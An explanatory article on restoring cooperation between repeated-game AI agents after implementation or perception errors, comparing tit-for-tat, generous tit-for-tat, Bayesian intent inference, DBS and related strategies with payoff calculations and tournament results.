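# Restoring cooperation between AI agents after misread moves lead to mutual defection

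## How a misread move ends cooperation between repeated players

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, and each can base its next move on earlier rounds. It is the standard model of cooperation when no higher authority can enforce a deal. It fits AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly, because two agents that trade data or divide up a job can each save effort by leaving the work to the other.

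This kind of cooperation breaks down easily. A misread or failed cooperative move leads one agent to retaliate, and the other retaliates in turn. Neither agent intended the conflict, and under some well-known strategies they can end it only by chance.

### The game and its payoffs

In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets R = 3 points, and if both defect, each gets P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. Because T > R > P > S, defection is the better move in any single round. The payoffs also satisfy 2R > T + S (6 > 5), so two players earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

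Rational players who play the game once both defect. In theory, they also defect in every round if they play a known number of times. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect then. Cooperating in the second-to-last round can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field by Szabó and Fáth, gives this proof and adds that people in experiments cooperate anyway, mostly while the end is still far off.

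In an open-ended game, by contrast, cooperation can be the better choice. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's; it is lower when the game is likely to stop or when the player is impatient. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, which cooperates until it sees one defection and then defects forever. Steady cooperation against it yields 3/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting yields 5 points now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), a threshold of 1/2 with these payoffs.

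Tit-for-tat is a much milder rule. A player using it cooperates first, then copies the other player's last observed move. An opponent who defects can restore cooperation by cooperating once and receiving zero for that round, so δ must be higher, at least 2/3, to deter defection. Around 1980, the political scientist Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a round-robin tournament with these payoffs. Tit-for-tat was the simplest of the fourteen entries and got the highest average score. It also won the second tournament, whose entrants had seen the results of the first.

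Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both memory-one strategies, in which each move depends only on the previous round. A memory-one strategy can be written as four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. (A fifth number covers the opening move.) Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), always cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1), and always defect is (0, 0, 0, 0). Grim trigger is (1, 0, 0, 0), as long as nobody makes a mistake.

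### Two kinds of error

An implementation error occurs when an agent intends one move but makes the other, and both agents see the move it actually made. For example, an agent might try to upload a dataset that its partner needs, but the tool call times out and both agents get a notice that the transfer failed. The partner receives nothing, which counts as a defection, but both agents agree about what happened.

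In a perception error, an agent carries out its intended move but the other agent misreads it. In another invented example, the upload succeeds, but the partner's parser drops the message because of a badly formatted field, so only the first agent's log shows a delivery. Szabó and Fáth likewise write that implementation errors usually become common knowledge, while perception errors leave the players with different records of the game. Engineers also use this distinction. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) describes network nodes that take the wrong action because of interference, and nodes that observe other nodes incorrectly.

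For the purpose of repair, whether an error counts as an execution error or a perception error depends on what the agents know afterwards. If an upload fails but the tool reports success, the error happened in execution, but it belongs with the perception errors because the two agents' logs disagree.

An agent that knows its own move and sees its own payoff can catch a misread move, because the four payoffs are all different. If it cooperated, 3 points mean that its partner cooperated and 0 that its partner defected. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, use this to justify treating the history of moves as public. When they do allow for misperception, they model it as a player miscounting her own payoff. In the model of *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014), by contrast, a player's payoff depends on its own move and the private signal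 it received, so a player who gets a false signal of defection also gets the payoff it would get if its partner had defected, and has no way to notice the mistake.

Perception errors therefore matter most where payoffs arrive late or are themselves noisy, which is probably true of much of what software agents do. An agent may not learn for days whether the data it received was any good, and by then it has already responded to the move it thought the other agent made.

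The noise rate ε is the probability that a single move goes wrong in a round. The simplest models treat errors as independent and symmetric, so an intended defection turns into cooperation as often as the reverse. *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) instead uses one probability for a misreading by one particular player and another for a misreading by both at once.

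### One error between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose X and Y both play tit-for-tat, and in round 2 Y means to cooperate but defects. This is an implementation error, so both players see the defection.

| Round | X | Y | Points (X, Y) | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | |
| 2 | C | D | 0, 5 | Y's mistake |
| 3 | D | C | 5, 0 | each copies the other's last move |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 5 | the same again |
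| 5, first case | C | C | 3, 3 | X was due to defect and cooperates by mistake |
| 5, second case | D | D | 1, 1 | Y was due to cooperate and defects by mistake |

X responds to the defection by defecting in round 3, just as Y goes back to cooperating. From then on, one cooperates while the other defects, and they swap roles every round. Each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

A perception error leads to the same alternation. If Y cooperates in round 2 but X misreads the move as a defection, X defects in round 3 and play continues as in the table. Here, though, the players' records of round 2 disagree, so X sees its own defection as retaliation while Y sees it as unprovoked. Yi and colleagues point out that this disagreement soon drops out of memory for players who remember only the last few rounds. With tit-for-tat, it is gone after one round, but the retaliation it started continues.

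Under these two strategies, the alternation continues until there is a second error. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, mutual cooperation resumes. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both players have defected, and each keeps copying the other's defection until another error occurs. A single mistaken cooperation then only brings back the alternation. To return directly to mutual cooperation, both players have to cooperate by mistake in the same round.

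Each player copies the other's previous move, so X's move in round 4 repeats Y's move in round 3, which repeated X's move in round 2. The game therefore contains two separate chains of copied moves, and every error flips one of them. If both chains are on C, the players cooperate. If one is on D, they take turns defecting, and if both are on D, they both defect every round.

If the players move in turn instead of simultaneously, there is only one chain. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied this version with implementation errors in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. When two tit-for-tat players take turns, one mistaken defection makes every later move a defection until the next mistake. This may be the more realistic case for agents that exchange messages, since they often take turns.

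### Why a little noise costs as much as a lot

Over a long game with simultaneous moves, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points a round at any noise rate above 0 and below 1. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (You, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) gives the general method for memory-one strategies under implementation errors. With error rate ε, an intended probability p of cooperating becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so noisy tit-for-tat is (1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε). Multiplying the two players' probabilities gives the chance of moving from any outcome (the rows) to any other (the columns).

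| Last round | to CC | to CD | to DC | to DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| CD | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DC | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

Each row must add up to 1, but in this particular pairing each column does too. So if all four outcomes have probability 1/4 in one round, they each have probability 1/4 in the next. You and colleagues note that with any noise the long-run distribution is unique and doesn't depend on the starting point, so every such game ends up at the equal split. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. A separate formula in Szabó and Fáth, for strategies that react only to the other player's last move, gives the same number.

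The same calculation applies to perception errors. Tit-for-tat depends only on the other player's last move, so a C misread as D and a C mistakenly played as D lead to the same next step with the same probability. This is true only of tit-for-tat and its close relatives. Rules that also depend on the player's own last move, or on who is to blame, can handle one kind of error and fail on the other.

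The noise rate ε affects how fast cooperation declines. Under implementation errors, the chance that a given player cooperates in round n is 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2ε)ⁿ. At a noise rate of 1%, this falls to about 75% by round 34 and 57% by round 100. Over a 200-round match, the two players average about 2.46 points per round at 1% noise and about 2.90 at 0.1%. Plain tit-for-tat therefore loses little in short interactions with rare errors, but it loses more in long relationships, where cooperation is worth most.

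Recovery is slow for the same reason. At 1% noise, mutual defection lasts about 50 rounds before an error turns it into alternation. The alternation lasts about another 50 rounds, and the next error is equally likely to restore cooperation or bring back mutual defection. Counting any returns to mutual defection, two tit-for-tat players need on average 2/ε rounds to get from mutual defection to the next round of mutual cooperation, which is 200 rounds at this noise rate.

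*Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) proposes that a strategy playing a copy of itself should average R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, minus an amount proportional to the noise rate. One error should then cause only a few defections, and halving the noise should halve the damage. Tit-for-tat fails this standard because halving the noise only delays the damage.

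Even 2.25 is a fairly generous figure, because it depends on errors in both directions. A failed tool call can turn cooperation into defection, but a crash is unlikely to do the reverse, such as uploading a dataset by accident. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), which covers reputation-based cooperation, models implementation errors in this one-sided way, with an agent that intends to cooperate sometimes failing because, for example, it lacks the resources. If the same errors occur in a game between two tit-for-tat players, the chains of copied moves can flip from C to D but never back, so mutual defection becomes permanent and the payoff falls to 1. At a 1% failure rate, this takes about 150 rounds on average.

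Grim trigger does even worse, because it is designed to defect permanently after a single error of either kind. That threat makes cooperation rational when no one makes mistakes, but it guarantees that cooperation will collapse once someone does. Hutter calls it hopeless to try to sustain cooperation with such a strategy under significant noise, whatever the other player does.

### What a repair has to achieve

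An agent stuck in mutual defection cannot tell from the last round alone whether its partner is defecting on purpose or retaliating after a misread move. With the standard payoffs, each time the agent cooperates against a steady defector, it scores P − S = 1 point less than if it had defected, and the defector scores T − P = 4 points more. The agent therefore needs to leave mutual defection quickly without rewarding a partner that defects deliberately.

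A strategy for restoring cooperation can be judged by its recovery time and its exploitation loss. Recovery time is the number of rounds from the breakdown to the next round in which both agents cooperate. Exploitation loss is how many fewer points a forgiving agent scores against a partner that never reciprocates than it would by always defecting. Without noise, tit-for-tat loses 1 point in total against such a partner, from its opening move, while an agent that always cooperates loses 1 point in every round.

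The scores Zagorsky and colleagues computed show how far apart the two goals are. Their game has turn-taking, implementation errors and a different payoff scale, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the partner's by more. The scores are for 100 rounds at a noise rate of 5%. The last column shows how much less each strategy earns against a steady defector than always defect, which earns 10.0 in the same position.

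| Strategy | Score against a copy of itself | Score against always defect | Exploitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 190.0 | −80.0 | 90.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 104.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Grim trigger | 28.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Going down the table, the safer rules cooperate less with a like-minded partner. Tit-for-tat loses almost half of what two unconditional cooperators earn, even though its partner never tries to exploit it. Several rules aim for a better tradeoff between safety and cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat randomly ignores some defections, contrite tit-for-tat accepts one retaliation after its own mistake, and win-stay, lose-shift changes its move after a bad payoff.

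## Judging whether a defection was an error

An agent that sees a defection has to decide whether to treat it as an accident or a choice. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this decision by forgiving defections at random. The methods in this section use the partner's past behavior, and sometimes its next few moves, to judge which it was.

### What a single defection reveals

Let p be the probability, before the move, that the partner intends to cooperate. The agent will observe a defection if the partner intended to cooperate and an error flipped the move, which has probability εp. It will also observe one if the partner intended to defect and succeeded, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − p). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the defection was an error:

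P(intended C | observed D) = εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)]

A defection is more likely to be an error than a choice only if p > 1 − ε, where p is the agent's prior probability that its partner meant to cooperate and ε is the noise rate. Mahadew and Shock (2026) start from this condition in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*. At a noise rate of 5%, an agent that was 97% sure its partner meant to cooperate should put the chance of an error at about 0.63, while an agent that was 90% sure should put it at only 0.32. The condition gets stricter as noise falls, because errors become a less likely explanation for a defection. At 1% noise, the agent has to have been more than 99% sure.

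The partner's next move is strong evidence of whether the defection was an error. At 5% noise, each observed defection divides the odds of cooperative intent by 19, and each observed cooperation multiplies them by 19. If the partner's intention doesn't change between rounds, a cooperative move right after the defection returns the odds to their earlier level, while a second defection cuts the probability of cooperative intent from 0.63 to 0.08.

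The formula also works for perception errors, with ε as the chance of misreading a move. If errors only turn cooperation into defection, as with a failed upload, the condition barely changes (p must exceed 1/(1 + ε), or 0.952 at 5% noise). But observed cooperation then proves that the partner meant to cooperate in that round.

Retaliating can be the worse choice even when the defection was probably deliberate. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and defected through an implementation error. If the agent retaliates, the two start alternating defections, and each loses half a point per round for about 10 rounds at 5% noise. That adds up to about 5 points, or more if the alternation turns into mutual defection. If the agent instead cooperates once more and the partner keeps defecting, the agent loses 1 point. By this rough estimate, the agent should cooperate again whenever the chance of an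 error is above about one in six. The estimate ignores partners that occasionally defect because they expect no retaliation, so an agent this lenient also needs to track how often it has forgiven.

### Counting defections over several rounds

Mahadew and Shock extend the one-move rule to a window of h rounds. They compare two explanations for the k defections in the window. Either the partner meant to cooperate throughout, which has prior probability pʰ, and each defection was an error, or it was hostile throughout and any cooperative moves were errors. The largest number of defections that the agent should attribute to noise is

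k* = ⌊ ½ ( h + ln[pʰ/(1 − pʰ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε] ) ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the cutoff would be half the window. The second term raises or lowers it according to how much the agent trusts its partner. With h = 1, the formula reduces to the condition p > 1 − ε. With five rounds, 5% noise and p = 0.954, pʰ is 0.79 and the agent should forgive up to two defections.

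A partner that defects on purpose in one of every five rounds fits neither explanation. Mahadew and Shock also work out a version that allows for such partners. It is less tolerant, and in the example above it forgives one defection instead of two.

### When both agents infer intent

Mahadew and Shock compared two kinds of learning agent under implementation errors that flip either player's move with equal probability. The intent-inferring agent treats each observed move as a noisy sign of a hidden intention, while the comparison agent takes moves at face value. Both learn by counting how their partner responds to each outcome, and both choose moves by active inference, a method from neuroscience that values a move for its expected payoff and for what it would reveal. They ran each pairing 30 times for 5,000 rounds, at noise rates from 0 to 25%.

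They gave the true noise rate, ε, to the intent-inferring agent but not to the comparison agent. They acknowledge that any advantage from inferring intent therefore comes partly from knowing ε.

Against tit-for-tat, the intent-inferring agent did better than the comparison agent until noise reached 25%, where the two performed about the same. At 10% noise, it and its partner both cooperated in about 70% of rounds. An agent that always tried to cooperate would reach about 74% against the same partner, so there was little room for improvement. Agents that planned only one round ahead hardly ever cooperated with tit-for-tat, because the reward for cooperating comes a round later.

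A high score is poor evidence that an agent has repaired cooperation. Mutual cooperation with a win-stay, lose-shift partner collapsed at any noise rate above zero, but both kinds of agent still scored well because they had learned to exploit the partner. This partner returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection, so an agent that always defects alternates between 5 points and 1. It averages 3, the same as under mutual cooperation, while the partner averages 0.5. The comparison agent scored slightly higher because the other agent's trust in its partner delayed the exploitation.

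When the intent-inferring agent played against a copy of itself, both cooperated in 80% of rounds at 5% noise and 60% at 10%. At 15%, the rate dropped to 25%, below the comparison agent's rate, which declined gradually.

The agents could still tell noise from hostility at that point. The formula allows two defections in five rounds at all three noise rates. At 15% noise, a consistently cooperative partner stays within that limit 97.3% of the time, and a consistently hostile one only 2.7%. But the agents' estimate of how likely the partner was to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation had dropped. By round 500, it was 0.954 at 5% noise, 0.907 at 10% and 0.761 at 15%. Over the agents' five-round planning window, the chance of continued cooperation was therefore 0.79, 0.61 and 0.26. The tipping point is an estimate of 0.87, which gives a five-round chance of one half.

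The collapse begins when a few errors close together convince one agent that its partner has turned hostile, so it defects on purpose. Its partner correctly recognizes this defection as deliberate and defects too. Both agents add these defections to their counts, which lowers p and makes the next error harder to forgive. This doesn't happen with a tit-for-tat partner, because it has no beliefs for the errors to change.

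This is more useful for explaining why the collapse continues than for predicting when it will begin. Mahadew and Shock measured p at round 500, when retaliation could already have lowered it, so their value of 0.761 may be as much a result of the collapse as a cause of it.

The speed of learning also matters. The table shows how often both players cooperated in self-play in the shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to choose their settings (five runs of 1,000 rounds each). The last row is the calculated rate for two agents that always try to cooperate.

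| Agent | Updates its model every | No noise | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers intent | 50 rounds | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Infers intent | 5 rounds | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Takes moves at face value | 50 rounds | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Takes moves at face value | 5 rounds | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Always tries to cooperate | – | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

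When an agent plays a copy of itself and revises its model every five rounds, it reacts to each short run of bad luck, and the copy then reacts to that reaction. With 50 rounds between updates, most of these runs average out. At 5% noise, the update interval made more difference than inferring intent. Slow updating does slightly worse when there is no noise, and it did not help against tit-for-tat, which always follows the same rule.

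Initial beliefs also had a large effect. At 15% noise, agents that started out expecting reciprocity still cooperated in 71% of rounds, almost the maximum, compared with 26% for agents that started with no expectation. Mahadew and Shock tested these beliefs only in self-play, so the result doesn't show how trusting agents would do against a partner that exploits them.

Bayesian attribution alone was also not enough. When the researchers removed the value the agents placed on information, neither kind of agent achieved mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat in more than 20% of rounds. This curiosity makes an agent try cooperating in situations it has rarely seen, including after a breakdown, which is how it learns that its partner will cooperate again.

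### Waiting to see whether the defection persists

A much older approach needs no probabilities of intent. Most well-known strategies follow fixed rules, so an accident stands out as a break in a pattern. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, built a program on this idea, the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS). It works as follows:

1. DBS starts by assuming that its partner plays tit-for-tat. It then estimates how the partner responds to each of the four outcomes of the previous round, giving recent rounds more weight.
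2. Once the partner has responded to an outcome in the same way several times running, DBS treats that response as a fixed rule.
3. If the partner breaks a fixed rule, DBS keeps playing as if the rule still held and starts counting violations. A single move that fits the rule resets the count to zero.
4. If the count exceeds a limit, DBS concludes that the partner has changed and starts learning new rules. It relies on the old ones until they fail as well. The limit in the most successful version was four.
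5. In every round, DBS searches ahead for the moves that would earn the most against its current model of the partner.

The limit has to be fairly high because errors can occur in consecutive rounds. In a 200-round game at 10% noise, a player has an 84% chance of erring in two consecutive rounds and a 16% chance of erring in three. Waiting loses a few points when the partner really has turned hostile. Au and Nau accept that loss because, in their experience, cooperation is hard to restore once both players are defecting.

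Au and Nau entered DBS in the noisy category of a 2005 tournament, part of a series held in 2004 and 2005 to mark twenty years since Axelrod's. The category had 165 programs, 200-round games and a noise rate of 10%. The best version of DBS came third with an average of 408.0 points per game, or 2.04 per round, while tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2. The two programs ahead of DBS each had a team of 19 others that lowered their own scores to raise its score. Au and Nau calculate that DBS would have beaten both if the teams had had fewer than ten members.

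The errors in this tournament were implementation errors, but players were not told when their own move had been flipped. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, note that the two players then remember the round differently, so for repair these errors can be grouped with perception errors. DBS can cope with them if the partner retaliates only briefly, because it treats the retaliation like any other temporary break in the partner's pattern.

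*Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes a later tournament of 176 strategies at 5% noise. Over 50,000 repetitions, DBS had the highest median score, 2.573 points per round, ahead of programs trained specifically for noisy play. It took about six times as long to run as one of those programs. In the tournament without noise, it came 12th.

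DBS has two serious weaknesses. Au and Nau point out that a "hypocrite" could play tit-for-tat most of the time and defect occasionally. Each cooperative move would reset the count, so DBS would never respond to the defections. DBS also fails to cooperate with a copy of itself. Hutter explains that each copy learns that the other is forgiving and defects, because that is the best response to a forgiving partner. Each then learns that the other is a defector. A developer who deploys many copies of a DBS agent would run into this problem, even though DBS wins tournaments.

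The open-source Axelrod library includes DBS. The library's notes suggest lowering the violation limit when noise increases, but Au and Nau's reasoning implies raising it, since more noise means more accidental violations in a row, so it is worth testing both. Au, Kraus and Nau later turned the detection method into a wrapper for any existing strategy and ran tournaments with it in two other noisy games, Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes.

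### Testing the rate of unprovoked defections

Hutter's own method would catch the hypocrite eventually, because it never resets its count. Let N be the number of times the agent has cooperated, leaving out its latest move, and let d be the number of times the partner defected in the round that followed. If the partner always rewards cooperation, d should be about εN. The test statistic is

z = (d − εN) / max{1, √(ε(1 − ε)N)}

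In the strategy Hutter calls Longterm TFT, the agent cooperates whatever the partner does as long as N is at least 5 and z is below 2. Otherwise it plays tit-for-tat. Hutter assumes implementation errors, and the agent counts the moves it actually made, including its mistakes. A partner that retaliates against the agent's accidental defections therefore doesn't raise the count.

At 5% noise, the agent forgives up to 9 unprovoked defections over 100 of its cooperative moves, when noise alone would produce about 5. Over 1,000 such moves, it forgives up to 63, when noise would produce about 50. A partner can therefore get away with defecting deliberately about 4% of the time over 100 moves but only 1.3% over 1,000, and the share keeps falling. A hypocrite that defects on purpose 5% of the time would typically exceed the limit after about 95 of the agent's cooperative moves.

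The agent runs the test every round, so an honest partner will also exceed the limit if the game is long enough. That does little harm here because the agent drops back to tit-for-tat, the honest partner keeps rewarding cooperation, and z soon falls below 2 again.

Hutter tested the strategy against 239 others at noise rates from 0 to 10%. It did better than generous and contrite tit-for-tat, especially under heavy noise, but worse than the programs that adapt to each opponent. He therefore added a second stage that switches the agent to the best response to its model of the partner if the expected payoff is significantly higher. The combination beat every earlier strategy at each noise rate he tried, but two copies of it fell into mutual defection, as also happened with DBS.

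His solution was to have the agent go back to forgiving if it has earned significantly less since switching than it did while forgiving. At 5% noise, the payoffs of two copies playing each other still drop for the first few dozen rounds but then recover. A second rule sends the agent back to forgiving if its partner is averaging more than 3 points per round, a sign of extortion. Together, the two rules lowered its score only slightly against the 239 strategies.

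### Judging by accumulated payoff

In many tasks, an agent can't observe its partner's moves at all. In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proposed that the agent use its own payoffs to judge whether its partner is cooperating. The agent cooperates while its total payoff is above a threshold and defects while it is below.

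The threshold comes from simulating many games between two cooperators and many between a cooperator and a defector. The cooperator is a policy trained to maximize both players' combined reward, and the defector is one trained to maximize only its own. The threshold for each round is (1 − α) times a low percentile of the cooperators' total rewards when they play each other, plus α times the average total reward of a cooperator facing a defector. A lower percentile or a higher α makes the agent more lenient, so it mistakes fewer cooperators for defectors but misses more defectors.

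This approach was tested in a fishing game whose players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point if caught right away, but 3 points if it is left to swim across and mature, so players cooperate by leaving young fish for their partner. The agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

The method also did well in a version of the video game Pong in which the player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2. It did much worse when the researchers made the losses rare and large, with a 0.1 probability of losing 20 points. The average loss was the same, but in games of 1,000 steps a defector could do a lot of damage before the agent could detect the defection from its own total. Facing a defector, the agent ended up 12.2 points worse off than if it had defected too, compared with 4.6 points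 in the ordinary version. A slower method, which estimates the expected harm of each move when the partner makes it, lost only 3.1 points.

Peysakhovich and Lerer emphasize that a partner can restore cooperation under their rule by raising the agent's payoff back above the threshold, which they call "giving flowers to apologize." How many rounds this takes depends on how long the breakdown lasted. With the payoffs used here and α = 0.05, the long-run threshold is an average of 2.85 points per round. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation and 10 of mutual defection, the partner has to cooperate for 2 rounds while the agent defects. If the mutual defection lasted 50 rounds, the partner has to do this for 37 rounds. Two agents that both follow the rule and have both dropped below the threshold are stuck, because mutual defection earns them 1 point per round, which pulls their averages down further.

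### Testing first, then punishing for good

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses formal hypothesis tests to decide when a partner has broken an agreement. Players agree to randomize, for example by cooperating with some fixed probability, but can observe only the resulting moves. Each player tests whether those moves fit the agreement and switches permanently to punishment once the evidence that they don't is strong enough.

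The proposed test has two versions. One tests after every round and keeps the total chance of ever punishing an honest partner below a level chosen in advance, even if the game never ends. It also detects a cheater in finite time on average, but the proof covers only partners that cheat in the same way throughout. The other version runs a separate test on each block of rounds. It deters any pattern of cheating but puts no overall limit on false punishment. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest pair will on average have a false alarm within 100 blocks.

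The uncertainty in the model comes from players deliberately randomizing, not from flipped or misread moves. But if the noise rate ε is known, a partner that always tries to cooperate looks just like one that chooses to cooperate with probability 1 − ε, so the tests should also work for noisy moves.

The permanent punishment is a bigger problem for repair because, as with grim trigger, one false alarm ends cooperation for good. A player that values each round at 99% of the one before loses 200 points as a result. To make recovery possible, an agent could keep the test and make the punishment temporary, though the proofs wouldn't cover that.

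### When the noise rate is unknown

Bayes' rule, Mahadew and Shock's formula and Hutter's test all take the error rate ε as given. For implementation errors, Hutter suggests that an agent estimate ε by comparing its intended moves with the ones it actually made. This works if the agent can see its own errors and its partner errs about as often. The estimate is rough at first. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate after 100 rounds will usually be between 1% and 9%.

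Overestimating and underestimating the error rate both do damage. Suppose the true rate is 5% and the agent is using Hutter's test. If it assumes 10%, it will forgive up to 15 unprovoked defections in 100, so a partner can get away with about 10 deliberate ones. If it assumes 1%, it will forgive only 2, so an honest partner will soon exceed the limit and the agent will go back to retaliating.

Estimating ε from the partner's defections is risky because an honest partner on an unreliable connection and a hypocrite on a reliable one can produce the same number of isolated defections. A hypocrite could therefore make the agent overestimate the noise. Mahadew and Shock suggest inferring the noise rate and the partner's intentions together, but leave this for future work. If the agent can see its own errors, it can use them to estimate ε in a way its partner can't manipulate.

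With perception errors, an agent can't learn from its own moves how often it misreads its partner. It needs an outside check, such as a delivery receipt, a payoff that arrives later, or the partner's log.

### How the two mistakes appear in the record

An agent that misjudges a defection may retaliate against an accident or forgive a deliberate defection. Au and Nau's data from the 2005 tournament illustrate both mistakes. The table gives the outcomes for three programs against the 105 entrants that weren't part of a team. Each outcome lists the program's own move first. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row.

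| Program | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% |
| DBS | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% |

If both players always tried to cooperate at this noise rate, they would see CC in 81% of rounds and CD and DC in 9% each. Tit-for-two-tats had almost twice as many CD outcomes as DC, so its partners exploited it more often than it exploited them, which suggests it forgave too much. Tit-for-tat had no such gap, but it achieved mutual cooperation far less often than tit-for-two-tats and DBS did with the same partners, so much of its retaliation must have been unnecessary. The two mistakes hurt scores about equally in this tournament, where tit-for-two-tats averaged 388.4 points per game and tit-for-tat 388.2. DBS cooperated about as much as tit-for-two-tats but had fewer CD outcomes.

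In a single game, the most useful figure is how often the partner cooperates in the round after the agent cooperates. If this rate is close to 1 − ε but the game still contains long runs of alternating defections, the agent is probably retaliating against accidents. If the rate is well below 1 − ε and the agent keeps cooperating, it is probably forgiving deliberate defections. Perception errors add defections that never happened to the agent's record, so the measured rate is too low until the agent compares its log with its partner's.

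Developers who run their own tests can measure both mistakes directly by logging, for each round, the move each agent intended, the move it made and the move its partner read. They can then count how many accidental or misread defections led to deliberate retaliation, and how many deliberate defections the other agent answered with cooperation.

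## Setting how often to forgive

Unlike most of the methods in the previous section, generous tit-for-tat doesn't require an estimate of the noise rate or a model of the partner. An agent using it always cooperates after observing cooperation, and cooperates with probability q, its generosity, after observing a defection. As a memory-one strategy, this is (1, q, 1, q). Like tit-for-tat, the rule reacts only to the partner's last move, so it can repair the damage from both implementation errors and perception errors.

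Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that adding some unconditional generosity to tit-for-tat makes up for its poor performance under noise without inviting exploitation. This holds only while q, the probability of forgiving a defection, stays below a limit.

### The highest safe value of q

If q is too high, the partner earns more by defecting than by cooperating. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give Molander's limit as the smaller of two numbers:

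q ≤ min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }

With the standard payoffs, the two numbers are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3.

Keeping q, the probability of forgiving, at or below the first number deters a single defection. A partner that defects once and then cooperates gets 5 points in the first round. In the next round it gets 3 if the agent forgives and 0 if the agent retaliates, for an average of 3q. It would have gotten 6 from two rounds of steady cooperation, so it gains nothing by defecting as long as 5 + 3q ≤ 6. A partner that defects every second round repeats this two-round pattern, so the same limit deters it.

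The second number is the highest q that deters permanent defection. A steady defector gets 5 points whenever the agent forgives and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4q, which is no more than 3 as long as q ≤ 1/2. An agent that considered only steady defectors would set q too high, because an occasional defector profits when q is between 1/3 and 1/2.

Discounting lowers both numbers because the gain from defecting comes a round before the punishment. If δ is the weight on the next round, the first number becomes 1 − (T − R)/[δ(R − S)] and the second becomes 1 − (T − R)/[δ(T − P)]. With the standard payoffs, the first is still smaller and equals 1 − 2/(3δ). So q can be as high as 0.30 at δ = 0.95, 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and 0.17 at δ = 0.8. This limit reaches zero at δ = 2/3, where plain tit-for-tat also stops deterring defection.

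Errors lower the limit on q a little more, because they weaken the link between what the partner does and how the agent responds. At 5% noise and without discounting, the highest safe q is about 0.29 under implementation errors and 0.27 under perception errors. The textbook value of 1/3 is therefore slightly too high for the noisy games it is meant for. In long games, 1/4 leaves some margin.

A 1992 simulation by Nowak and Sigmund made the value of 1/3 well known. As Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe it, the simulation started with 99 randomly chosen strategies that react only to the partner's last move, plus one close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates with probability 0.99 after the partner cooperates and 0.01 after the partner defects. It used the standard payoffs, and strategies that scored above average became more common. At first the strategies closest to always defect took over. Once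 they had run out of partners to exploit, the near-copy of tit-for-tat spread. Much later, all the others were replaced by the strategy closest to always cooperating after the partner cooperates and cooperating with probability 1/3 after the partner defects.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved a simplified version of this result with three strategies: always defect, near-tit-for-tat, and a generous strategy that always returns cooperation. When generosity is below the limit, only the generous players survive from some starting populations. Above it, with the standard payoffs, near-tit-for-tat can survive alongside them. Near-tit-for-tat occasionally defects by accident, and overly generous players punish these defections so rarely that it gains from them.

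### What each level of generosity gains and costs

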